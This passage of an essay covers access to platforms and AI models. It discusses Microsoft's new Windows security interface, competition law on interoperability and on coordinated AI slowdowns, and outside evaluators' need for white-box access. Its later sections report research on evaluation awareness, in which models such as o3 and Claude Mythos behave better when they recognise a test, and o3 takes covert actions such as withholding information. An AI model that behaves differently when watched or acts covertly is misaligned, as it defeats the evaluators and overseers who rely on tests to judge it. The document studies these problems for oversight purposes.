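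The rule on gradual release addresses what went wrong in July 2024. It applies to "security product updates", a term broad enough to include pattern files like CrowdStrike's as well as code. It leaves the testing to the vendors, so Microsoft does not have to approve each response to a new attack.

How well vendors comply is harder to judge. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Microsoft vice president David Weston said dozens of vendors had met the requirements, while others needed more time to change their code or architecture. A vendor must comply to remain a member "in good standing". Microsoft therefore judges whether its competitors are careful enough, though customers would probably want someone to make that judgment.

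### The Windows endpoint security platform

Microsoft opened a private preview of the new interface, the Windows endpoint security platform, to selected vendors in July 2025 and released it on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the first version lets security products running in user mode monitor files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager (the part of Windows that tracks resources such as open files and running programs), and block activity they identify as harmful.

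Two independent researchers have reverse-engineered the platform. *WESP* (DbgMan, 2026) reports that Microsoft has added a kernel driver to Windows that turns system activity into 45 types of event. Security products supply the rules, which can block program launches, registry changes or file operations. The driver itself contains no malware detections.

macOS checks each action with the security tool as it happens, whereas a Windows product can send its rules ahead of time and let Microsoft's driver apply them. *The Windows Endpoint Security Platform From the Outside* (s4dbrd, 2026) explains that under the older Windows arrangement, a vendor's kernel driver might hold up a program while it waited for a verdict from user mode, but the new driver can apply a rule immediately. Checks too complicated to express as a rule, such as scanning a large file, presumably still happen in the vendor's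 own software.

Vendors' rules will still enter the kernel, as CrowdStrike's pattern files did, but Microsoft's driver will read them. Microsoft wrote that driver in Rust, a programming language that guards against CrowdStrike's mistake of reading past the end of a list. Microsoft evidently does not consider Rust complete protection, since Windows also has ways to recover when a rule causes trouble during startup.

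A serious defect in Microsoft's shared driver, however, could affect customers of every vendor that uses the platform, not just one vendor's customers as in 2024. Sharing one driver may still be worthwhile if Microsoft tests it more thoroughly than many vendors test theirs, but it makes Microsoft's testing much more important.

### Who is using it, and whether kernel drivers remain

Microsoft lists eight products that are adopting the platform, including its own. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release their versions before the end of 2026, and ESET in February 2027. CrowdStrike's Falcon is due in the first quarter of 2027, and products from SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI are due by the middle of the year. Microsoft Defender is also due in the first quarter, but only as a preview.

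Windows still allows kernel drivers, and vendors are not about to stop using them. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the move as partial, with products relying far less on kernel drivers. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said in Microsoft's announcement that the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon customers already had. That suggests CrowdStrike, whose driver caused the outage, may keep running one on its customers' machines alongside the platform.

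Vendors also have practical reasons to keep some drivers. Sophos described five drivers in its Windows product: two for files and processes, two for network traffic and one that loads early in startup. The platform could take over much of the work of the file and process drivers. But Microsoft does not list network traffic among the areas for the first release. Sophos also said that a vendor needed an early-loading driver to register as an antivirus product and turn Defender off. Unless Microsoft changes that requirement, a vendor cannot leave the kernel completely and still replace Defender.

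### Did the tools lose anything, and did crashes fall?

There is little evidence about how much moving out of the kernel weakens detection. The best evidence would compare the same product, with and without its kernel component, against the same attacks, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Vendors' statements suggest some loss. Sophos said that its file drivers capture extra detail, though it was describing Windows before Microsoft released its platform. Trend Micro (2026) says that where an operating system does not support its kernel drivers, its network tools can run at user level and provide "basic detection functions". This arrangement differs from Microsoft's platform, but it suggests that user-mode network inspection can do less than inspection in the kernel.

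The Mac is a more encouraging precedent. Security companies have sold Mac products without kernel extensions for years, and SentinelOne advertised its version as "first class protection", though it had a commercial interest in saying so. Microsoft's platform is too new to provide much evidence.

Speed is just as uncertain. Microsoft said in 2024 that it was working with vendors to reach the same performance outside the kernel. Applying rules inside Microsoft's driver should avoid some delays, but this is a prediction rather than a measured result.

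Security vendors ran their tools in the kernel in large part to resist tampering, and Apple and Microsoft have both tried to protect the tools in other ways. macOS asks for an administrator's password when a system extension tries to unload itself, and the new Windows platform checks a program's credentials before letting it set rules. An outside test by s4dbrd had mixed results but found no memory-corruption bug.

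CrowdStrike's faulty file of July 2024 was for Windows machines only, so the fact that Macs kept running doesn't show that Apple's approach prevents crashes. Tony Anscombe of ESET told Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, that the severity "would have probably been very different" if Falcon's process had run in user mode. He is almost certainly right about that bug, but neither Microsoft nor the vendors appear to have released figures showing whether Windows machines now crash less often overall. Any improvement since 2024 might also come from releasing updates gradually, which vendors could do without leaving the kernel.

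### Control of the interface

Microsoft's competitors worry that they will be able to detect only what Microsoft chooses to report. ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* warned that reducing kernel access "could undermine security vendors' ability to protect systems effectively". ThreatDown, the business arm of Malwarebytes, competes with Defender, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Microsoft Can Improve Trust Following Global IT Outage*, an opinion article, said the ideas from the September 2024 meeting were promising but that the way Windows works with other companies' security products remained a central problem.

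If attackers start abusing a part of Windows that none of the 45 event types covers, a vendor with a kernel driver may be able to write code to watch it within days, but a vendor that relies on Microsoft's events has to ask for a new one and wait for a Windows update. Microsoft could refuse for a good reason, such as the risk of slowing every PC, or because Defender has another way to detect the attack, and the vendor would have trouble telling which.

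But the new arrangement differs less from the old one than vendors sometimes imply. Since Microsoft introduced PatchGuard, security companies have not been free to modify the Windows kernel, and their drivers have relied on notifications that Microsoft designed. If they left the kernel, they would lose the freedom to run their own code there alongside those notifications, and to improvise when the notifications fall short.

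Microsoft seems to have understood the suspicion that it would favour Defender, its own security product. It promised vendors an "equal and transparent" process, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, and dozens of them commented on the engineering. Cimpanu describes their involvement as Microsoft's way of avoiding accusations of favouritism. Florin Virlan of Bitdefender said his company had helped shape the platform's foundations since the private preview. This consultation is much better than what Symantec and McAfee got in 2006, but it gives vendors influence only as long as Microsoft wants their cooperation. They can decline to adopt a poor interface while they can still use kernel drivers, but they would lose that bargaining power if Microsoft closed the kernel.

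### Must Defender use the same interface?

Microsoft plans to put Defender on the platform but has no legal duty to do so. Under the 2009 undertaking, assuming it is still in force, Defender could keep a kernel driver indefinitely as long as other vendors could have the same access. Defender's version is only due in preview in early 2027, so Microsoft cannot push its rivals out of the kernel soon.

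Microsoft's new driver is part of Windows and will stay in the kernel whatever happens to Defender. But rivals have little ground for calling it part of Defender, because it has no detections of its own and takes rules from outside companies. They would have a stronger case if Microsoft later gave Defender events or rules that the public interface lacked.

Outsiders can check for this to some extent. Microsoft has released a file that names many of the new driver's functions, which makes the driver easier to study. s4dbrd's analysis and the three earlier public analyses it credits, one of them from Elastic, all came before the platform's general release. Researchers with the same skills could probably also find out whether Defender was getting information by another route.

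### Possible remedies

Several remedies from the earlier disputes could be applied to the platform. The easiest is publishing specifications, which the 2009 undertaking already requires for any interface that Defender uses. Published specifications give every vendor the same information, but they do not help a vendor that needs an event Microsoft has never created.

Advance notice of changes, the subject of Kaspersky's complaints about Windows 10, would help protect vendors from updates that break their products. Notice will matter more once several products depend on one interface, because a change to how the interface handles rules could break all of them at once. Microsoft could also promise to keep each event available for a minimum number of years, which the undertaking does not require. That promise would slow Microsoft's engineers and might oblige them to preserve an interface with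 a security flaw, so it would need an exception for urgent repairs.

An outside arbiter could deal with the harder case, in which Microsoft refuses a vendor's request for a new event, citing security or performance. The arbiter could examine confidential evidence that Microsoft would not show a competitor. The court struck out the European Commission's plan for a monitoring trustee, but Microsoft could voluntarily agree to a narrower version. Microsoft has little reason to do so while vendors can still fall back on their own drivers, but vendors would be wise to ask for an arbiter before they give those drivers up.

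## When competition law lets a platform refuse access

If Microsoft refused to add an event to its new Windows security platform, a vendor that had given up its kernel driver might have to rely on competition law. The 2009 undertaking would not help unless Microsoft's own security products used the missing interface. European competition law might help, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a dominant company may have to build a new interface so that another company's app can work with its platform.

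### The Android Auto judgment

Android Auto is Google's system for showing smartphone apps on a car's built-in screen. Outside developers adapt their apps to it with templates that Google supplies for particular categories of app. In 2018 the Italian energy group Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google first answered that it had templates only for media and messaging apps, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a press summary by the Court of Justice of the EU of its ruling. Google later cited security and the need to allocate its resources sensibly. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. Google appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice how to apply the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position.

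The main obstacle for Enel was a 1998 case, *Bronner*. The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted access to a much larger rival's nationwide home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, the rival had no objective justification, and the network was indispensable to the newspaper's business. The publisher could still sell through shops and kiosks or send copies by post, so it lost. It made no difference that a newspaper of that size could not afford its own delivery network.

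Enel would have failed this test. Drivers could use JuicePass on their phones, and the Enel company that ran it managed more than 60% of Italy's electric vehicle charging stations.

The Court did not apply the indispensability requirement from *Bronner*, because Google had not built Android Auto solely for its own business. That requirement protects a company's freedom to choose whom it deals with and its incentive to invest in things that competitors would like to share. The Court thought these concerns did not justify such a strict test when the owner had developed the platform for others to use. A dominant owner of such a platform can therefore break the law by refusing to connect an app, even if the connection would only make the app more attractive to consumers.

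The refusal must still be capable of harming competition. A court has to ask whether the refusal made it harder for competition to continue or grow. The court can find harm even if the app's maker and its competitors all stayed in business and expanded.

The lack of a template for charging apps did not by itself justify Google's refusal. A platform owner can refuse access if building a template would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or be impossible for other technical reasons. Otherwise it must build the template within a reasonable time. It can charge an appropriate price, which takes account of the cost, the applicant's needs and the owner's right to some benefit from the work.

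Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling favoured the Italian authority. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) emphasised the new duty to create interoperability, while Arnold & Porter's *The CJEU's Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU* (2025) called the ruling "not a straight win" for the authority. The Court had left the facts to the Italian judges, who might have accepted Google's security concerns. Conventus Law reports that they instead confirmed the decision against Google.

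A template is a form of mediated access, so the judgment is more useful to a security vendor that wants a new event from Windows than to one that wants to run its own code in the kernel. Microsoft built its security platform for other companies to use, as Google did with Android Auto. Microsoft could refuse to add an event that would destabilise Windows, but not merely because the event doesn't exist yet. It could much more easily defend refusing raw kernel access on security grounds, especially after the CrowdStrike outage.

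### Free access under the Digital Markets Act

A case under the ordinary competition rules can take years: Enel asked for access around 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) was meant to be quicker. It applies to large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and nobody has to prove that a particular refusal harmed competition. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let other companies' products work with its operating system's hardware and software features as effectively as its own products do, and it may not charge for this. Microsoft's 2009 undertaking set a similar parity duty, but the DMA's extends well beyond security software.

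Article 6(7) also lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of the operating system, if it justifies them. Apple and the Commission disagreed about what integrity means. In 2025 the Commission told Apple how to open iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as smartwatches. Apple objected that the makers would get private information, including the contents of users' notifications. Displaying a message on a watch does not damage the iPhone, but the watch's maker might misuse the contents. Apple's objection therefore had more to do with privacy than with integrity as the Commission understood it.

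The Commission rejected Apple's broader approach. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that, according to the Commission, the EU's legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access and had chosen integrity alone. The Commission also said Apple could not refuse a company because Apple distrusted it, calling trust "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control", which nobody else could verify. This reasoning stops a platform owner from using distrust as an excuse to exclude competitors, but it also makes it harder to exclude a company that there is good reason to distrust. To refuse a vendor like Kaspersky, the platform owner would need a demonstrable technical reason or a government ban.

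The Commission was more cautious with Google. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI assistants on the same terms as Google's own assistant, Gemini. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, these include waking an assistant by voice, reading the screen and operating other apps for the user. Google must make most of the changes by August 2027, and must share new functions of these features as soon as its own services get them.

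Google may limit five of the features to assistants that meet set standards of privacy, security and integrity. One of these is screen automation, in which an assistant operates an app in the background as a person would, for example to order dinner. Such an assistant can also spend someone's money or send messages in their name, so some vetting seems reasonable, even if it fits poorly with the Apple decision. Wolters Kluwer calls the two decisions a "blatant contradiction" and notes that one of Google's criteria is whether a developer keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities, which comes close to a test of trust.

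The larger problem is Google's role in the vetting. The Commission says that Google and independent third parties will certify assistants, but according to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves those third parties, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant is causing serious harm. It must decide each application within four weeks and use objective criteria, but some of these, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are hard for an outsider to check.

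*The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) argued in April that forcing Android open would make it less secure. The certification scheme, which was not in the Commission's April draft, answers part of that objection. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, was more worried that without intervention one company would come to dominate AI services. Both dangers are real, and the certification scheme is meant to address both, but it will work only if the Commission notices when Google rejects a good competitor.

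Google's obligations are binding, but the European Commission cannot fine it in this type of proceeding, according to *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission would have to open a separate case for non-compliance. On 28 September, Google asked an EU court to annul the decision, Digital Policy Alert reports.

### Why American law is less helpful

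American law gives companies much more freedom to refuse their competitors. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a rival telephone company complained that Verizon was mishandling the rival's requests to use its network. A telecommunications statute required Verizon to share the network, but the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not separately require it to. The Court reasoned that forced sharing could discourage investment, that judges were poorly placed to set the terms, and that making competitors negotiate could help them collude.

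The Supreme Court left room for exceptions. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), it had ruled against a company that owned three ski areas and stopped offering a joint ticket with a smaller competitor. The company also refused to sell the competitor lift tickets, even at the full retail price. In *Trinko*, the Court placed that case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The ski company's decision to end a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement had counted against it. Verizon, by contrast, had never offered the disputed service voluntarily and had to build new systems to provide it.

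The two legal systems differ widely on the last point. Google also had to build something new for Enel. In Europe, that did not justify refusing access unless it raised a security or technical problem, but an American court would probably count it in Google's favour. In the United States, a security company that Microsoft shut out of the kernel after twenty years would have a better claim than a new company asking for access, though still an uncertain one.

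### A monitoring company and a nonprofit evaluator

Suppose an AI company sells agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on a customer's computers) and its own tool for monitoring them. A small firm that sells a competing monitor asks the company for a live feed of each agent's actions and the raw chain of thought behind them. A nonprofit evaluator, which charges nobody for its work or its reports, asks for a helpful-only model, permission to study the model's activations, and training records. The company refuses both requests.

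Under the *Android Auto* judgment, either applicant would first have to show that the AI company was dominant. This would be difficult while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell competing models. The monitoring firm could argue that the market is narrower because customers who have built their business around one company's agents cannot easily switch, and only that company can supply data about those agents. The nonprofit could make the same argument, but it would still have to connect the company's power in that market to some harm to competition.

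The monitoring firm also has to show that the AI company built the relevant part of its system for others to use. The firm has a good argument for access to the feed of actions if outside developers already connect their tools to the agents. The argument is harder to make for the raw chain of thought, because companies withhold it from customers. The AI company would argue that it never opened that part of the system to outside developers, so *Bronner* applies and the firm must prove that it cannot compete without the chain of thought. The firm might fail to prove this, because a monitor that watches only actions is worse but still useful.

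The nonprofit is asking for access to things that the AI company plainly made for its own use. Few outsiders see the company's training records, and it has no template for showing them to anyone. *Bronner* would therefore apply in full. Under its test, an applicant must need the access to compete in a market. The nonprofit does not compete in one, though the access may well be indispensable to its research.

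The small firm's case and the nonprofit's differ most clearly on harm to competition. If the AI company's own monitor gets the feed and the small firm's does not, customers will tend to buy the company's monitor even if the other is better designed. Refusing the nonprofit could leave the public exposed to a dangerous model, which may be a far greater harm, but no competitor loses a sale. The nonprofit's best argument might be that buyers need independent reports to compare models on safety, so suppressing them weakens competition between AI companies. That argument is economically plausible, but the Court decided nothing close to it in Enel's case.

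The AI company could cite security as a reason to refuse either applicant. It might say that competitors could use raw reasoning text to train an imitation of its model, or that someone could steal a helpful-only model from the nonprofit. The monitoring firm could propose a narrower interface, such as one that runs the firm's detection software on the AI company's servers and returns only alerts. If that interface were safe, the AI company would have to build it. The nonprofit could offer similar precautions, but a court would consider them only if the nonprofit had first established an abuse.

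Even a successful claim would help the monitoring firm more than the evaluator. A court can order a company to build a standard interface at a fair price. The evaluator may also need to interview staff, read internal messages and publish findings the company dislikes, and nothing in *Android Auto* resembles an order to allow this.

The DMA would probably not help the nonprofit either. Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants that the Commission has designated, so it would not cover an AI company's training records. If the monitoring firm's product ran on Android, the firm might get the same phone features as a Google monitor, because the Commission has told Google to provide a separate process for services that do not use AI. But the Android decision, which opens the phone to other companies' AI, does not let outsiders inspect Gemini. It guarantees that outside developers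 can run Google's on-device models as effectively as Google's own services can, but this is still only black-box access.

In the United States, the monitoring firm would have a realistic claim mainly if the AI company had supplied the feed for years and then cut it off when launching its own monitor. The nonprofit would have even less chance than in Europe.

European competition law treats a charity that sells services much like any other business, so nonprofit status alone does not settle an evaluator's position. An evaluator that charged for its work and competed with a testing service sold by the AI company would look more like the monitoring firm. Few evaluators are in that position, and those that are might be less credible judges of a competitor's product. A general right of access for evaluators would have to come from contracts or AI safety statutes.

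### When rivals share evaluators or safety rules

Competition law can also be an obstacle when AI companies agree to outside evaluation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements to limit output.

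*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies competition law to a scheme in which AI companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop developing any that failed. Other companies would then pause work on similar models. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and highest if the companies sign a formal pact. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

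Notifying competitors, verifying compliance and punishing defectors make such a scheme work, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In a 1978 case, engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

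Companies can share an evaluator without creating this problem. If METR examines four companies separately and each decides what to do about its own results, the companies have not agreed to limit anything. The risk increases if the evaluator tells one company about another's unreleased models or launch dates, or if the companies agree that its verdict will bind them all. ProMarket raised a similar concern about an alliance of technology companies that planned to exchange sensitive security information. An evaluator with deep access to several competitors therefore needs strict internal barriers for antitrust reasons as well as for security.

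A lawsuit soon tested how much coordination the law allows. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. But he also proposed common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably in public.

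Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They alleged that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want an injunction and triple damages, and that their complaint rests on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance.

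According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. The subscribers cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent. The request is weak evidence, since a careful company would also ask permission before acting. OpenAI's policy chief gave the subscribers stronger evidence by confirming that its joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun several weeks earlier. The subscribers will still need to prove that the companies agreed to release worse products, not just that they worked together on safety.

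The suit poses little threat to evaluators themselves. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. By the same reasoning, they should not object to Anthropic admitting embedded evaluators on its own. They would have more reason to object if competitors agreed to let those evaluators enforce a common limit on how fast the companies move.

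Few people outside the companies wanted to give them an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as a way of keeping competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The scope of the request was also unclear. Law360 described a "broad exemption", but Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

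Others thought a waiver unnecessary. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows a good deal of joint safety work. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so their answers do not represent the whole profession, but the objection is serious because large AI companies could agree on tests that small competitors could not afford.

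The experts suggested that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter could cover what a shared evaluator may tell each company and who decides what happens after a failed test. It would not stop private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers from suing, or bind state attorneys general. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require companies to stop at set danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring by doing so.

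## What access to a model's internals reveals, and how it could be given safely

Competition law offers little help to nonprofit evaluators that want to study a model's activations, so they have to persuade AI companies or legislators that the access is worth its risks. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues for this access on the grounds that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better because of it. An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs could then approve a model that behaves much worse in ordinary use.

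### Models that behave differently in tests

Apollo Research uses the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. Models sometimes write in their raw chain of thought that they may be in a test, which is the easiest sign to spot. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, record such remarks from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

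A model may remark in its reasoning that it is being tested without changing its behaviour as a result. Apollo and OpenAI studied whether such remarks affect behaviour by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measuring how often it then acted covertly, for example by withholding relevant information. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

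This is good evidence that recognising a test improved o3's behaviour, because the researchers changed only the reasoning. But an experiment on one model can't establish Apollo Research's broader conclusion that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Even with its reasoning unedited, o3 acted covertly in 13.2% of cases, so the ordinary test still detected the problem, though it understated it.

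The experiment also needed less access than Apollo's title suggests. Ordinary customers cannot edit a model's reasoning, but a company could let an evaluator edit it without revealing any activations or weights. The argument for giving evaluators that deeper access depends on models recognising a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

### What activations can reveal

Researchers use probes to look for awareness that a model doesn't express in its written output. They give the model two sets of prompts that differ mainly in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test, and find a pattern in the activations that separates the two sets. They can then check for the same pattern while the model works on a new task.

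Anthropic used probes of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview, together with an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness expressed in the model's reasoning. With a related method called Natural Language Autoencoders, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned it.

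If these figures are right, an evaluator who read only Mythos's reasoning would have missed most of the cases. But the figures depend on the accuracy of the tools. A probe may respond to something that tends to accompany tests, such as stilted wording, and a verbal description of activations may be wrong.

Anthropic got stronger evidence from steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. The patterns seem to influence what the models do, although suppressing them may also have disturbed other things.

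All these results about activations come from Anthropic's own staff. They are evidence that white-box methods work, but not that outsiders would find anything the developer had missed. Apollo proposes that if a company's internal evaluations relied on some form of access, its outside evaluators should get the equivalent, unless the company can show that the evaluators do not need it. Under this rule, a company that has built a tool for suppressing evaluation awareness, for example, would have to let outsiders use an equivalent.

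Parity with a company's own staff would achieve little if those staff never study activations, so Apollo Research also asks that every company provide at least the raw chain of thought, activations, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further). Microsoft's 2009 undertaking had no such minimum. Apollo tests models for the leading AI companies and would benefit from such a rule, but so would its competitors.

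Deeper access is one possible response to evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, also recommends keeping models' reasoning readable by humans and strengthening the safeguards that operate after release. Stronger safeguards would help even if every test before release proved misleading.

### How the argument has held up since 2024

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, before evaluation awareness became a worry. They did so partly because they considered black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently when a particular input appears. A tester who does not know the trigger could ask thousands of questions without finding it.

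Later experiments mostly support the case for access to a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues cite several from 2024 and 2025 in which researchers who could manipulate a model's internals found harmful abilities or weaknesses that prompting had missed. Less intrusive access also helps. An evaluator who can see the probability a model gave to each possible next word, rather than only the word it chose, gets results with less random noise and needs fewer samples. Better access can also benefit the company by showing that an evaluator has overestimated a danger.

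Much of this research used open-weight models, which anyone can download, because few outsiders can study the internals of the most advanced commercial ones. The two papers making the argument also share an author, Stephen Casper, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo, co-wrote the 2024 paper. But support for the general point is now much wider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny.

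Evaluation awareness also weakens one of the best arguments for black-box tests, given in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, that they reflect how a system behaves in practice. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results show only how it behaves in tests. White-box results have a different weakness because a suspicious pattern in the activations may never lead to a harmful action. Evaluators therefore need black-box tests to find out what a model does and white-box methods to judge how far to trust those tests.

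### Three levels of access

Evaluators and companies often call access "deep" or "sufficient" without saying what they mean. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information about how the company built and tested it.

AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can query the model before release, perhaps in a helpful-only version, and learns basic facts such as its standing instructions and which topics the company excluded from training. This is enough to find out whether the model will competently help with a cyberattack when asked. If the model does badly, the evaluator cannot be sure whether the model lacks the ability or whether further training would bring it out.

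With AL2, the grey-box level, the evaluator can fine-tune the model and find out. AL2 also includes next-word probabilities, some activations and more detail about training data, such as how much of it has dangerous uses. It includes the responses of the company's safety filters too, so the evaluator can tell whether a filter or the model itself stopped a harmful answer. But the evaluator can only observe activations, not change them, and so cannot determine whether a model would behave worse if it stopped recognising the test.

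AL3, the white-box level, allows that experiment because the evaluator can alter activations as well as read them. The evaluator also gets the company's full internal test reports. Even with AL3, the evaluator cannot establish that customers will get the model it examined, since the company may change the model considerably in the weeks before release.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the results. This is sensible but somewhat circular, because someone (at present, the developer) has to estimate how capable a model is before choosing how thoroughly to test it.

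Researchers disagree about which access level should include the raw chain of thought, so a company that says it gave evaluators "AL2 access" would still need to list what they received.

### Which dangers come with which access

Each level also increases what a thief could steal or a careless evaluator could leak. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and governments, list seven categories of danger. These are theft, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access, capability reconstruction (learning enough about how a company built a model to build a similar one) and safety bypass (getting past a model's safeguards).

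They use a matrix to rate the combinations of these categories and types of access as high, medium or low. A high rating means the access is the main means of attack, and the attack would be much harder without it. There are six types of access in the study's summary but eight rows in the matrix, partly because the matrix separates training data from evaluation results.

Read access to a model's internals, for example, gets a high rating for theft because someone could copy the weights. But the same row also covers activations. An evaluator who receives selected activations through an interface never holds the weights and would have to reconstruct them from what the interface reveals. Researchers have recovered parts of models this way, but the risk is much smaller than if the evaluator had the weights file. The high rating therefore fits raw access better than access through an interface.

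The matrix rates the theft risk of plain querying as medium because a model's answers could be used to build an imitation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used its models' answers this way. But customers can also collect answers, so an evaluator adds little to this danger unless it sees something they do not, such as the raw chain of thought. The matrix rates the total danger of each kind of access, while a company deciding whether to admit an evaluator should care more about how much danger the evaluator would add.

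Evaluation results get a high rating for accidental exposure, since they can reveal a model's weaknesses to anyone who finds them. This is probably the most realistic of these examples, because it can start without an attacker, when someone puts a file in the wrong place.

Google, which supported the study, has an interest in the subject because it develops AI and decides how much access to give. It also rents out secure hardware of a kind that Hurel and colleagues recommend. However, they conclude that outside access calls for protections suited to each case, "not a blanket restriction".

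### What went wrong at METR

The precautions that METR published in February 2026 include six levels of confidentiality and an animal codename for each unreleased model, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its answers. Staff log in with physical security keys or similar devices, and new employees practise handling awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that if they say "we don't have access to that model" about one model, refusing to comment on the next would suggest that METR does have access to it.

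The following month, attackers got into a METR researcher's system. According to METR (2026), the researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app with a fault that silently switched off its login check. The server was open to the internet for several days. An attacker took a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks.

METR did not notice at first because it often runs very large tests. The developer had also given it free credits, so there was no bill to cause alarm. But METR's internal barriers kept the researcher from accessing unreleased models, so the attacker could not access them either. METR's rules about personal servers had not been clear enough.

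The second incident, in May, came closer to exposing something sensitive. After a tip that hackers were targeting it, METR found them systematically probing its public systems, possibly to get access to advanced models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool through the website where it publishes transcripts of its tests, and a bug in the tool made unpublished data reachable. Someone had mistakenly put sensitive model data in the database, which was supposed to hold nothing sensitive.

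METR took the tool offline during its first response to the attack and put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it. The attackers had briefly probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

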